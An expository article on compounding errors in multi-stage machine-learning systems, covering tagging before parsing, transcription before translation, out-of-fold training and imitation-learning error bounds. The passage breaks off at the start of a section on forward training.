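# Compounding errors when models learn from inputs produced by earlier model stages

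## What changes when a model reads another model's output

Many machine-learning systems divide a task into steps and assign each step to a model. For example, a speech recognizer produces a transcript and another model translates it, or a language model writes a plan and then works from it. Developers usually train each step on correct examples, because human annotators produce those. In use, later steps receive the earlier steps' output, including any mistakes. One early mistake can then lead to several more, an effect called error propagation, cascading errors or compounding errors. It has two separate causes. The faulty input may lack information that the later step needs, or the later step may never have learned to handle such input.

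*A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (Shimoji, 2026) describes a small system that automatically glosses Irabu, an endangered language of the southern Ryukyu Islands in Japan. A gloss is a label that linguists write under each morpheme (the smallest meaningful piece of a word) to record its function, such as genitive, past tense or focus. After a program cuts the words into morphemes, a tagger assigns each morpheme a part of speech, and a glosser uses the morphemes and their tags to pick the glosses. The particle *ga* occurs 112 times in the corpus under six different glosses, and its form gives no clue to which one applies. When its tag is "focus particle", though, the gloss is "focus" in all 28 cases. A glosser that relies on this pattern will therefore pick the wrong gloss if the tagger mistakenly tags *ga* as a focus particle.

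A *stage* is one step of a decomposed task, done by its own model or by a repeated call to a shared one; the tagger and the glosser are each a stage. *Gold inputs* are correct and usually human-made, like the tags that Shimoji wrote by hand for the glosser. *Machine inputs* are produced by an earlier stage, or an earlier step of the same model, like the tags that the tagger predicts. The *expert*, or teacher, is the person, program or stronger model that supplies the correct output for a given input; here it is the linguist. *Behavior cloning* is supervised training on inputs and outputs recorded while the expert was in control. The term comes from robotics but applies equally to the glosser. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps or stages in a run, and the *error rate*, ε, is the chance of a mistake at one step, measured on the training distribution. Machine inputs differ from machine-made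 training targets, the outputs that a model learns to reproduce, which are the subject of "model collapse".

### Three scores for one system

We can separate the two causes with three scores. As an invented example, suppose stage one is right 95% of the time. After training on gold inputs, stage two gives the right answer 90% of the time on correct inputs and 40% on wrong ones. Retraining it on machine-produced inputs changes those figures to 89.5% and 60%.

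- Trained and tested on gold inputs: 90.0%.
- Trained on gold inputs, tested on machine inputs: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.
- Trained and tested on machine inputs: 0.95 × 89.5% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.0%.

This system loses 2.5 points when it runs on machine inputs, and retraining recovers 0.5 of them. Those 0.5 points had been lost to *input shift*, the difference between the inputs a stage was trained on and those it receives in use (also called covariate shift or distribution shift). The other 2.0 points are *inherited error*, the loss that remains however well the later stage is trained, because the machine input lacks or distorts information.

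Retraining raised accuracy on wrong inputs from 40% to 60%, but overall accuracy rose by only about half a point. Correct inputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so each point lost on correct inputs cancels 19 points gained on wrong ones. If accuracy on correct inputs had fallen to 88.9% instead of 89.5%, retraining would have made the system slightly worse. Some loss on correct inputs is likely because nothing in a machine-generated input marks it as wrong, and a stage that learns to give doubtful inputs less weight will also give less weight to correct ones.

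The 2.0 points are only an estimate of inherited error, since the retrained stage may itself fall short of what its inputs allow. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, make this exact. Let v be the upstream model, w the downstream model that training produced, w\* the best possible downstream model and w† the best possible one that has to work from v's output. The expected excess loss of the system, E[ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w\*)], is then a sum of three terms:

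- upstream error, E[ℓ(w†∘v) − ℓ(w\*)], which is inherited error;
- downstream approximation error, which arises when w† lies outside the family of models that the designer chose;
- downstream estimation error, which comes from finite training data and imperfect optimization.

Errors in one model's output can greatly reduce the accuracy of the next model. Wu and colleagues tested a system that estimates depth from a pair of camera images and then detects cars in the resulting 3D scene. The car detector reached an average precision of 39.91 with estimated depth and 68.06 with true depth. The second model can also get worse when the first model's average error falls. A different training loss cut the depth model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the retrained car detector's average precision fell to 38.75. The new loss favored nearby points, and most cars are far away.

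Pedestrian detection also got worse after the change, with the score falling from 34.42 to 27.64 for the same type of detector, even though the evaluation covered only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new depth estimates were better. Here the problem was in the downstream detector. When Wu and colleagues trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. A low score after retraining is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the input is missing information.

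### The comparison on real systems

Few experiments report all three scores. *Extracting Symptoms and their Status from Clinical Conversations* (2019) does so for models that list a patient's symptoms, and whether the patient has them, from a transcript of a medical visit. The gold inputs are manual transcripts, and the machine inputs come from a speech recognizer that gets about 20% of words wrong. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (2020) also reports all three, using an entity model to find technical terms in scientific abstracts and a relation model to label how pairs of terms relate. The retrained version learned from out-of-fold predictions, in which the entities for each tenth of the data came from an entity model trained on the other nine tenths. Both studies measure F1, which combines the share of correct answers that a model finds with the share of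 its answers that are correct.

| System and measure | Gold training, gold test | Gold training, machine test | Machine training, machine test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical system, accuracy | 90.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Clinical symptoms and status, F1 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Relations in scientific abstracts, F1 | 69.1 | 49.7 | 48.1 |
| Irabu glosses, accuracy | 93.7 | 89.7 | not measured |

Retraining recovered nothing in the clinical case and lowered the score by 1.6 points in the scientific one. Input shift can hardly improve a model's score, so the third score reflects one particular attempt at retraining, and a better attempt might have scored higher. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach* suggests that extra noise in the training data likely caused the drop. In the clinical case, patients tend to mention a symptom several times in different words, which may have reduced the effect of transcription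 errors regardless of the training data.

Shimoji left retraining on predicted tags to future work, but split the 405 test glosses by whether the tagger had been right. The glosser scored 96.0% where the tag was right, practically the same as with gold tags, and 21.8% at the 34 positions where it was wrong. A glosser trained without any tags scored 49.4% at those 34 positions, so a wrong tag was worse than no tag. Across the whole test set, the harm nearly cancelled the benefit. Compared with using no tags, predicted tags added 2.72 points at the correctly tagged positions and lost 2.32 at the others. This is a case of input shift, in which the glosser had seen only correct tags in training and followed the wrong ones even though the morphemes still held usable evidence.

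Even with gold tags, the glosser's accuracy was only 65.3% at those 34 positions, against 96.3% elsewhere, so the tokens were hard to begin with. Comparing accuracy after good and bad inputs therefore exaggerates the damage that bad inputs do, because difficult items cause errors in both stages. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) contains a similar warning about a pipeline that classifies peer-review comments and then adjudicates disputes between reviewers and authors. The adjudication error rate was 31.41% after clean upstream output and 47.45% after imperfect output, but entries with upstream problems accounted for only 15.73% of the erroneous words.

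Speaker attribution, the task of deciding whether two transcripts record the same person, gives clearer evidence of input shift. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) compares classifiers trained on human transcripts with classifiers trained on the output of the speech recognizer used in the test. On machine transcripts, all five types of model did worse when trained on human transcripts than when trained on the recognizer's output. The average loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.346 in AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But without any training on transcripts, the best AUC was higher on the output of a recognizer with a 21% word error rate (0.74) than on human transcripts (0.71). One possible reason is that a recognizer may spell an unusual pronunciation phonetically where a human typist writes the intended word, so a correct transcript can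 omit information that the attribution model could use.

### Why retraining cannot restore lost information

Suppose two source sentences need different final answers, but stage one turns both into the same output. If stage two sees only that output, it has to give both the same answer, and at least one will be wrong. Training can only teach it which answer is more often right. To distinguish the two sentences, stage two needs either more information from the source, such as the morphemes that the Irabu glosser reads alongside the tags, or outside knowledge.

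Text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a database query, show that outside knowledge can make up for little of what an earlier stage omits. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which stage one selects the relevant database columns and stage two writes the query from that selection. On four versions of the Spider benchmark, stage one omitted a needed column for between 24 and 55 questions per version. Queries for those questions succeeded only 16% to 39% of the time, compared with roughly 70% to 82% for each full set. Many of the successes were results that matched by chance. Some came from world knowledge, as when the language model could supply a city's airport code without a lookup table, and a few came from guessing a column's name.

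In the same system, training could help with surplus columns but not with missing ones. A query writer trained on exactly the right columns is unprepared for a flawed selection, a criticism that *JOLT-SQL* (2025) also makes of an earlier two-stage system. Glass and colleagues therefore added random irrelevant columns to the training inputs so that stage two would learn to ignore them. To avoid missing columns, they set stage one to select generously. They found that final accuracy tracked a measure that heavily favors completeness (a rank correlation of 0.91, averaged over four test sets), while the correlation for an evenly balanced measure was −0.62.

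Passing more information forward reduces what is lost between stages. *Solving the problem of cascading errors* attributes the problem to passing on only the single best answer, and proposes sampling over the possible labels at every stage. But the extra information helps only if the later stage can separate the correct candidates from the incorrect ones. In *A Frustratingly Easy Approach*, when the entity model misses an entity, all of that entity's relations are lost too. Keeping many more candidate phrases preserved 96.7% of the true relations on a news and web dataset, but relation F1 there barely changed, at 64.6 against 64.8.

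In other cases, the information survives but the later step fails to use it. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) studies a model that reasons in numerical codes instead of words. The codes it generated often contained the correct answer, but the part of the model that reads them had adapted to a different mixture of codes during training. The natural remedy in this case is more training on the model's own codes.

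### The right output for a wrong input

Retraining on machine-produced inputs requires a target for each one, and a wrong input may not have an obvious target. Suppose a question asks for the cheapest book and stage one drops the price column. If the original query stays as the target, stage two learns to write column names that are missing from its input, and the query fails whenever it guesses the name wrong. Someone would have to write a target that fits the remaining columns, and that target might just be a statement that the question has no answer. Dropping the example removes the kind of case that retraining was meant to cover.

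In the clinical study, annotators had marked symptoms on the manual transcripts, and a program transferred the marks to the machine transcripts by matching words. The matching failed for 9.1% of the labels, which the researchers discarded. The retrained models therefore had fewer labels to learn from, probably fewest where the recognizer had done worst, which may partly explain why retraining gained nothing.

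Methods differ in how they choose the training target when the input comes from a model. Glass and colleagues can keep the original query as the target, since it remains correct when its input gains irrelevant columns. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* trains on the model's own reasoning only where a check has confirmed the final answer. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) studies a language model that revises a draft over several rounds. It computes new targets by aligning the current draft with the reference text, so that even a bad draft has a correct next edit. Scheduled sampling, a method for text generators, keeps the original next word as the target whatever the model wrote before it. In DAgger, a method from robotics, the expert labels the inputs that the learner encountered.

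### Three arrangements

How far these answers apply depends on where the machine inputs come from. With *separate models in a row*, such as the tagger and the glosser, the inputs to stage two stop changing once stage one is finished, so a developer can run stage one over the training data, store the results and train stage two on them. If every stage has gold outputs, the developer can also measure the gap between actual and expected outputs at each stage, as *QUIVER* (2026) does over 1,500 runs of one system.

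A model applied repeatedly to its own output has no such fixed set of inputs, because every change to the model changes what it will read next. It also tends to run for many more steps. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step run has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The rate may not stay constant, since after one mistake the model is reading something unlike its training data. *LaDiR* (2025), another system that reasons in numerical codes, addresses this by training the model first on correct codes and then on codes it generates itself. In the second phase, the training signal for the final answer passes back through the generation steps. *Beyond Replacement* mixes correct tokens with the model's own from the start, because early in training the model's predictions are too unreliable to learn from alone.

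*An agent whose actions change what it observes* has a different problem, because its mistakes can lead to situations that are rare in its training data. A driving model that steers slightly too far to the right will next receive a camera image from nearer the edge of the road. The image is accurate, no stage has lost information about the scene, and the correct label is clearly whatever a good driver would do from there. But good drivers seldom end up there, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of the way back. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies this loop from action to observation as the cause of covariate shift in imitation learning. Collecting *on-policy data*, meaning inputs gathered while the model being trained is in control, fills the gap.

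Such data help most when *recoverability* is high, meaning that a single wrong step does little harm if the expert takes over afterwards. Recoverability is high for a car near the edge of a wide road, which can steer back, and low for a program that has deleted the only copy of a file. The corrections in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* assume recoverability after one step, which the paper calls "often a very strong requirement". Software agents built on language models combine this arrangement with the previous one. They read the error messages that commands return, which are accurate observations, but they also reread their own earlier notes, which can be false.

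## Two trained stages in a row: tagging before parsing, transcribing before translating

A dependency parser identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on. In "she kept old letters", *old* depends on *letters*, and *letters* depends on *kept*. Many parsers take part-of-speech tags as input along with the words, so a tagger has to run first. Developers usually train both on the same treebank, a collection of sentences whose tags and dependencies linguists have marked by hand.

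Running the finished tagger over the shared treebank gives the parser unrealistically accurate tags to train on, because the tagger has already learned from the correct tags for those sentences. If a surname occurs only once in the treebank, the tagger has learned its tag from that occurrence and will probably get it right there. In new text, it has to infer the tags of unfamiliar names from their spelling and the neighboring words, and is sometimes wrong. The parser's training data would therefore contain far fewer of these errors than its input in use. In the extreme case, a tagger that had memorized the whole treebank would reproduce the gold tags.

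### Out-of-fold prediction

The usual solution is out-of-fold prediction, which parsing researchers call jackknifing. No tagger labels a sentence that it learned from:

1. Split the treebank into n equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a tagger on the other n − 1.
3. Use that tagger to tag the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every fold, so that the whole treebank has predicted tags.
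5. Train the parser on the predicted tags, with the hand-marked dependencies as targets.
6. Train a final tagger on the whole treebank. This one supplies the parser's input in use.

The match is approximate, because each temporary tagger learns from less data than the final one and tends to make more mistakes. Using more folds narrows the gap but requires training more taggers. Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, surveyed 70 parsing papers that use the method and found that about 80% used ten folds. They think the habit began with a treebank of Wall Street Journal text, where ten folds happen to give about the same tagging accuracy in training as in testing.

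They then tested the method on 26 languages, measuring the percentage of words for which the parser finds the correct head (the unlabeled attachment score, or UAS). Their taggers averaged 94.1% accuracy. Parsers trained on gold tags averaged 79.7 when tested on these taggers' output, and parsers trained on out-of-fold tags averaged 80.8. With gold tags in both training and testing, the average was about 84.5. Tagging errors therefore lowered the score by 4.8 points, and training on out-of-fold tags recovered 1.1 of them. This gain is slightly overstated because it uses the best number of folds for each language. Using ten folds for every language reduced it by 0.2 points. The gain also varied widely, from 3.9 points for Danish to 0.1 for Arabic. Earlier studies that Agić and Schluter cite also had mixed results. In one, on Chinese, the method helped one parser and hurt another.

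Retraining helped far more when the tagger was poor. In a second set of tests, Agić and Schluter used taggers designed for languages with no hand-tagged text. These taggers learn from tags a program transferred from other languages, and they were right only 71.7% of the time. The table gives the average UAS on their output.

| Tags in the parser's training data | UAS |
|---|---|
| Gold | 60.6 |
| Out-of-fold, best number of folds | 64.7 |
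| From taggers trained on a small share of the treebank, usually 5% | 68.6 |
| From the same poor tagger used in the test | 75.4 |

The poor taggers had not learned from the treebank, so Agić and Schluter could run them over it without folds. The third row comes from taggers they deliberately weakened by training them on little data. The number of errors was then closer to what the parser would meet in use, but the errors were still of a different kind. Matching the actual errors added another 6.8 points. Many of a poor tagger's mistakes are probably consistent. If it always labels a certain auxiliary verb as a noun, for example, the parser can learn what that label means.

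However, a parser that has adapted to one tagger may not work well with another. The parsers trained on the poor taggers' output scored 76.2 when given the good taggers' output, only 0.8 points more than with the poor tags and 3.5 less than parsers trained on gold tags. A developer who replaces the tagger should therefore expect to retrain the parser. *An Empirical Comparison of Parsing Methods for Stanford Dependencies* (2014) found a smaller drop, of about one point, when a parser received another system's tags instead of its own, though differences in tag quality may also have contributed.

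Retraining brought no clear benefit when the parser had to work in a new language. The parser saw only tags, not words, and learned from treebanks in other languages. Training on machine-made tags lowered the average by 1.1 points with several source languages and by 0.1 with the best single one. A likely reason is that taggers for different languages make different mistakes, so training on one tagger's mistakes prepares the parser poorly for another's.

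### Stacked sequential learning

Out-of-fold prediction can also help a model that takes its own earlier output as input. Cohen and Carvalho (2005), in *Stacked Sequential Learning*, studied programs that find the signature at the end of an email by labeling each line as signature or not. One program labeled each line separately and got 3.47% of lines wrong. Another also used the previous line's label and got 31.83% wrong, although the extra information should have helped.

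The second program had learned from correct labels. In the training emails, every signature line except the last was followed by another, so the program gave the previous label too much weight. In use, it would wrongly mark a line in the middle of a message as signature and then mark every line after it the same way. Cohen and Carvalho tested this explanation by randomly swapping the features of about 10% of the training lines with those of other lines in the same email. This made the previous label a less reliable clue, and the error rate fell to 2.18%.

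Their proposed remedy, stacked sequential learning, uses two classifiers. The first labels every line without using any labels as input. The second takes as input the line and the first classifier's predictions for nearby lines, and it is trained on predictions made by five-fold cross-validation. In use, the second classifier never receives its own output, so a false alarm cannot spread down the message line by line. Stacking thus replaces a model that uses its own predictions as input with two fixed stages. Forward training later extended the idea by training a separate model for each step.

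With only the previous line's prediction as extra input, stacking had an error rate of 2.63%. Adding predictions for 20 lines on either side reduced it to 0.71%, compared with 1.17% for a conditional random field, a model designed for labeling sequences. That drop came from wider context, including lines further down the message, rather than from a better match between training and use. Stacking improved the simple classifier on eight of nine labeling tasks and made no difference on the other. It requires training K + 2 classifiers for K folds, or seven in these experiments. Cohen and Carvalho suggest a version that takes less computation when data is plentiful, in which the first classifier learns from one half of the data and labels the other half for the second.

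### Passing several candidates forward

Both methods above change what the second stage learns from, but the first stage still outputs only one answer. In *DPH Parser* (2026), the tagger instead outputs several possible tags for each word, each with a probability, because the most likely tag does not always lead to the best parse of the whole sentence.

Let x be the sentence, z a possible output of stage one and y a possible final answer. The probability of a final answer then takes every z into account:

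P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | z, x)

Suppose the tagger gives "noun" a probability of 0.6 and "verb" 0.4. If the word is a noun, the parser gives analysis A a probability of 0.55 and analysis B 0.45. If it is a verb, the parser gives A 0.05 and B 0.95. If the tagger passes on only "noun", the parser will choose A, even though B is more likely overall. The total probability of A is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, and that of B is 0.65.

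Summing over every possible tagging of a long sentence usually takes too much computation. *Solving the problem of cascading errors*, by Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), therefore uses sampling. The system draws one output from the first stage according to its probabilities, passes it to the second stage, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent final answer. Neither model needs retraining, but both must provide usable probabilities.

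Those probabilities can be badly wrong. The email program already weighed alternatives, using the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable sequence of labels for the whole message. It still mislabeled nearly a third of the lines, because the probabilities came from a model trained only on correct previous labels. Passing candidates forward therefore does not fix input shift by itself. Stacking combines the two ideas by giving the second classifier the first one's numerical confidence in each label and training it on out-of-fold examples, so that it learns how reliable that confidence is.

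A third option is to drop the first stage. The best parser in *CAIT* (2026), a toolkit for analyzing conversations between children and adults, does not take part-of-speech tags as input, so tagging errors cannot affect the parse. The toolkit includes a separate tagger only for users who want tags in the output.

### Training a translator on recognizer output

In speech translation, a recognizer transcribes the audio and a second model translates the transcript. Retraining the second model on faulty transcripts requires a correct target for each one. The existing reference translation can serve as that target because it translates what the speaker said, so recognition errors don't affect it. A developer can run the recognizer over the training recordings, pair each machine transcript with the existing translation, and train on the pairs. The same is true of parsing, since a wrong tag does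 not change the sentence's correct dependencies. In the clinical study, by contrast, the labels were attached to particular words in the transcript, and some became unusable when the recognizer changed those words.

A correct target translation can still depend on information that is missing from the input. *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "This gift is full of affection", in which the recognizer replaces "affection" with a similar-sounding word that means "application". A translator can learn to correct this error because "application" is unlikely in a sentence about a gift. If the recognizer writes "fifty" for "fifteen" in a list of prices, the context may not show which number is right, and the translator can only guess.

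Di Gangi, Enyedi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Clean and Noisy Speech Transcripts*, measured how much such training recovers. They took a translator trained on about 16 million English–Italian sentence pairs and trained it further on 250,000 segments of TED talks, using either manual transcripts or the output of a general-purpose recognizer. The recognizer had presumably not learned from these talks, so the researchers did not need folds. Its word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by words in the correct transcript) was 11.0% on the test talks.

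They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference. The translator trained on manual transcripts scored 34.9 on manual transcripts and 25.9 on machine ones. Training on machine transcripts raised the second score to 28.3, recovering 2.4 of the 9.0 points lost. Some of this gain probably came from handling punctuation better, which the recognizer has to guess. Training on manual transcripts both with and without punctuation raised the score on machine transcripts from 25.9 to 26.9, even though these manual transcripts contained none of the recognizer's misheard words.

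Training on machine transcripts alone lowered the score on manual ones from 34.9 to 34.0. Training on both kinds avoided this drop, scoring 35.0 on manual transcripts and 28.2 on machine ones. The mixture mattered more when the translator was trained only on the TED talks. There, training on machine transcripts alone lowered the score on manual ones from 30.3 to 25.8, while the mixture kept it at 30.1.

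Most of the remaining loss came from wrong words. On manual transcripts without punctuation, the translator trained on the mixture scored 33.2. Missing punctuation explains about 1.8 of the 6.8 points between its scores on manual and machine transcripts, and recognition errors explain the other 5.0. Human judges compared its translations of machine transcripts with those of the translator trained on manual transcripts. They preferred the translator trained on the mixture in 21.7% of judgments and the other translator in 10.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Di Gangi and colleagues found that the retrained system mostly repaired punctuation and small words such as articles and prepositions. In one talk, the recognizer wrote "is the assistant captain" for "as the assistant captain", and the retrained translator restored the "as". Errors in content words generally remained, as one would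 expect if the transcript no longer contained the information needed to correct them.

### Simulated recognition errors

Recordings with reference translations are scarce, so Li and colleagues added artificial errors to ordinary translation data. They simulated only substitutions because these made up most of their Chinese recognizer's errors: 6.4 points of its 9.4% word error rate, compared with 2.3 for deletions and 0.7 for insertions. During training, each source character had a certain probability of being replaced, while the reference translation stayed unchanged. They tried four kinds of replacement: a special placeholder, a character drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, a frequent character, and a character with the same pronunciation.

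They tested the translators on news text after replacing characters with others that sound the same. In some versions, the translator also received the pronunciation of each character in Pinyin, the standard romanization of Mandarin. The noisy scores are averages over three test sets with different numbers of errors.

| Chinese–English translator | BLEU, clean text | BLEU, noisy text |
|---|---|---|
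| Standard training | 22.62 | 19.76 |
| Pinyin added | 22.69 | 20.04 |
| Placeholders replace 20% of characters in training | 23.17 | 20.87 |
| Both | 23.37 | 22.45 |

Pinyin alone added 0.28 points on noisy text and noisy training alone added 1.11, but together they added 2.69. Pinyin can show the correct pronunciation when the character is wrong, but a translator trained on clean text learns little from it, because the characters in that text are always right. In noisy training some characters are wrong, so the translator learns to use the Pinyin. The test favors the method because every artificial error had the same pronunciation as the correct character. A real speech recognizer also gets sounds wrong, and then the Pinyin would be wrong too.

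The placeholder does not resemble anything a recognizer outputs, yet it improved scores on both clean and noisy text, so training inputs can be useful without copying real errors exactly. Li and colleagues intended the replacements partly as regularization, to keep a model from depending too heavily on any single character, which would explain the higher score on clean text.

The three-score comparison puts these experiments side by side. The last column gives the share of the loss that retraining recovered.

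| Second stage | Gold training, gold test | Gold training, machine test | Machine training, machine test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser after a good tagger, UAS | 84.5 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 23% |
| Parser after a poor tagger, UAS | 84.5 | 60.6 | 75.4 | 62% |
| English–Italian translator, BLEU | 34.9 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 27% |
| The same, trained on TED talks only | 30.3 | 22.3 | 23.9 | 20% |
| Chinese–English translator, simulated errors, BLEU | 22.6 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 39% |

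The poor tagger is the exception, probably because the parser also receives the words as input. A wrong tag on a common word removes little information, and a parser that has learned to correct for the tagger's usual errors can recover most of what it needs. A good tagger's errors tend to fall on rare or ambiguous words, where the words themselves help less. The English–Italian translator receives only the transcript, so it usually can't recover a word that was transcribed incorrectly.

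### Cascades against direct models

A system that transcribes and then translates is called a cascade. A direct model translates audio without first producing a transcript, so it avoids transcription errors. It also keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice. But it needs recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer than the transcribed speech and translated text that can be used to train the stages of a cascade. Newer direct systems, called speech language models, reduce this disadvantage by attaching an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on text.

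Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, compared 12 cascades, four older direct models and six speech language models on 16 benchmarks. All had fewer than 32 billion parameters. The cascades were the most reliable overall, and the best speech language models matched or beat them in several settings. The older direct models were behind both. On FLEURS, a benchmark of read sentences, translation from English gave these scores on xCOMET, an automatic quality measure:

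| System | Type | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | speech language model | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | speech language model | 94.4 |
| Canary + Aya | cascade | 93.6 |
| Seamless + Aya | cascade | 93.2 |
| OWSM + Aya | cascade | 91.8 |
| Seamless | older direct model | 88.6 |
| OWSM | older direct model | 51.7 |

The other four speech language models scored between 71.0 and 82.2. OWSM gained 40 points when it only transcribed and left the translation to the language model Aya. Here, using a strong translator evidently improved the score far more than avoiding a transcript did. The best cascade and the best speech language model differ by about one point, and Papi and colleagues cite two points as the difference at which human judges agree with the ranking 90% of the time.

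Comparisons between whole systems mix the effect of the transcript with differences between the language models. *Hearing to Translate* partly separates the two by comparing Qwen3-Omni with four cascades that use a text model from the same family, Qwen3. Qwen3-Omni beat all four in five of seven tests, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and lost to one cascade in each of the other two. This suggests that skipping the transcript helps slightly, although Qwen3-Omni also had additional training on speech.

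*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) also found Qwen3-Omni ahead of two cascades for translation into English, scoring 0.880 on a similar measure against their 0.861 and 0.852. It attributes the difference to error propagation, but the systems use different language models, so the scores alone cannot establish the cause. In *Ti-Audio* (2026), a speech language model for Tibetan outperformed the cascades that the researchers built for comparison. Tibetan has little training data, and a cascade with a weak speech recognizer is easier to beat.

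Cascades did better in other recent tests. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) connected speech encoders to language models and found that the combination still trailed a cascade in English-to-German translation. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a team that chose a cascade for that year's IWSLT, an annual speech translation competition, because cascades had performed best the year before. Overall, cascades beat older direct models and are close to the best speech language models.

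Inherited error is easiest to see in noisy recordings. Papi and colleagues added background noise to FLEURS and found that five of the six speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades. The outputs they inspected showed that recognizers often invented text under noise. The language model could not check the audio, so it repeated the invented text or made it worse. On emotional speech, though, most speech language models did worse than the cascades, even though cascades translate from a transcript, which drops the tone of voice. This result does not prove that tone was useless, because an automatic measure of translated text may not register its loss. Cascades were also strong on long recordings, where two of the speech language models lost more than 90% of their quality.

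In a small human evaluation, with 60 items for each of eight language pairs, the average scores were 81.66 for a cascade, 80.41 for a speech language model and 78.33 for an older direct model. The ranking varied by language pair. The speech language model left out parts of the source 10 times, compared with six for the cascade.

A single speech language model can also transcribe speech and then translate it. The model then works from a transcript it produced itself, but still has the audio if the transcript is wrong. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) notes that this approach has outperformed direct translation, and argues that the advantage depends mainly on the large amount of training data available for it. The researchers created more training data for direct translation by having another system translate transcripts of existing recordings. As they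 added data, direct translation improved more steadily than transcribing first, so the advantage of transcribing first may shrink as such data become more plentiful.

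## Steering a kart and reading handwriting: the quadratic bound and DAgger

A tagger passes its output to a parser once per sentence, but a program that steers a kart in a racing game makes about a thousand decisions per lap, and each one affects its next input. Such a program is called a *policy*, written π, and it chooses an action in each *state*, or situation. The expert's policy is π\*. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the kart is off the track, and J(π) is the expected total cost of running π for T steps.

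### The quadratic bound

Behavior cloning trains a policy on states that the expert reached. Suppose the trained policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of those states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage over a whole run can grow with the square of the horizon:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the chance of leaving the expert's path. Until the policy first acts differently from the expert, it is in states the expert could also have reached, so its error rate there is ε. Over T steps, the chance of at least one different action is therefore at most Tε. The other factor comes from what happens afterwards. The policy may then be in states unlike any in its training data, so the bound uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. That adds at most T to the total, and Tε times T is T²ε. Syed and Schapire's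 *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* proves an equivalent result for rewards in a few lines. It also covers experts who sometimes act differently in the same state, but its general bound for them contains √ε in place of ε, which is much weaker because an error rate of 1% then counts as 10%.

Losses this large do occur in some tasks. *Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of course slides, describes a task in which the first choice leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward at every later step or to one that never does. In a 100-step version, a policy that chooses wrongly at the start 10% of the time but otherwise copies the expert perfectly has an error rate of only 0.1% averaged over the expert's 100 steps. Yet it loses about a tenth of the total reward, or 10 steps' worth, which equals T²ε. If the errors were spread evenly over the run, the worst-case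 loss would be about half as large, because later errors affect fewer steps (an error at step 60 can affect only the last 41). The loss would still grow with the square of T.

The bound is a worst case, and it is far too pessimistic for many tasks. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most any policy can incur. A later analysis, covered in the next section, found that behavior cloning with a different training loss can avoid quadratic growth in some settings.

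### Kääriäinen's sequence example

Errors can also accumulate in sequence labeling, where the program's output changes nothing in the outside world. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen studied classifiers that label a sequence from left to right and use the previous label as input. He showed that a classifier with an error rate of ε on correct previous labels can make this many mistakes, on average, when it labels T items with one of two labels:

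T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

A simple invented example produces the same formula. Suppose a program reports at every step whether a lamp is on, using its own previous report and a sensor that detects whether someone has just pressed the switch. The sensor is wrong with probability ε. If the program received the lamp's true previous state instead of its own report, a fraction ε of its reports would be wrong. Because it uses its own reports, one sensor error makes every later report wrong until another sensor error cancels it.

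Let p_t be the chance that report t is wrong, with p_0 = 0. A report is wrong if the previous one was right and the sensor failed, or if the previous one was wrong and the sensor worked:

p_t = (1 − p_{t−1})·ε + p_{t−1}·(1 − ε)

Solving this gives p_t = (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2, and adding up p_1 to p_T gives Kääriäinen's formula. For an error rate of 1%, the numbers are:

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if errors did not carry over (Tε) | Expected mistakes | T²ε |
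|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

With 100 steps, the program makes about 29 mistakes instead of one. An unsigned reply to machine-learning researcher John Langford's blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* explains that the number of mistakes is roughly T²ε/2 for short sequences. In long sequences, the errors begin to cancel each other, and the program ends up wrong about half the time, no better than a coin toss.

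The result applies to a program that uses only the current input and its previous label. Langford wrote in *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions* that the partly finished proof covered systems that pass on single bits, and that a proof for other kinds of message seemed difficult. He also suggested predicting each label from the whole input sequence, without using any predicted labels. An error rate of ε would then mean only Tε mistakes, but that error rate may be much harder to reach. In the lamp example it is impossible to reach, because working out the state at step 100 would require combining 100 sensor readings, any of which could be wrong.

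### Forward training

Ross and Bagnell proposed a remedy called forward training, which trains a separate policy for each step of the run:

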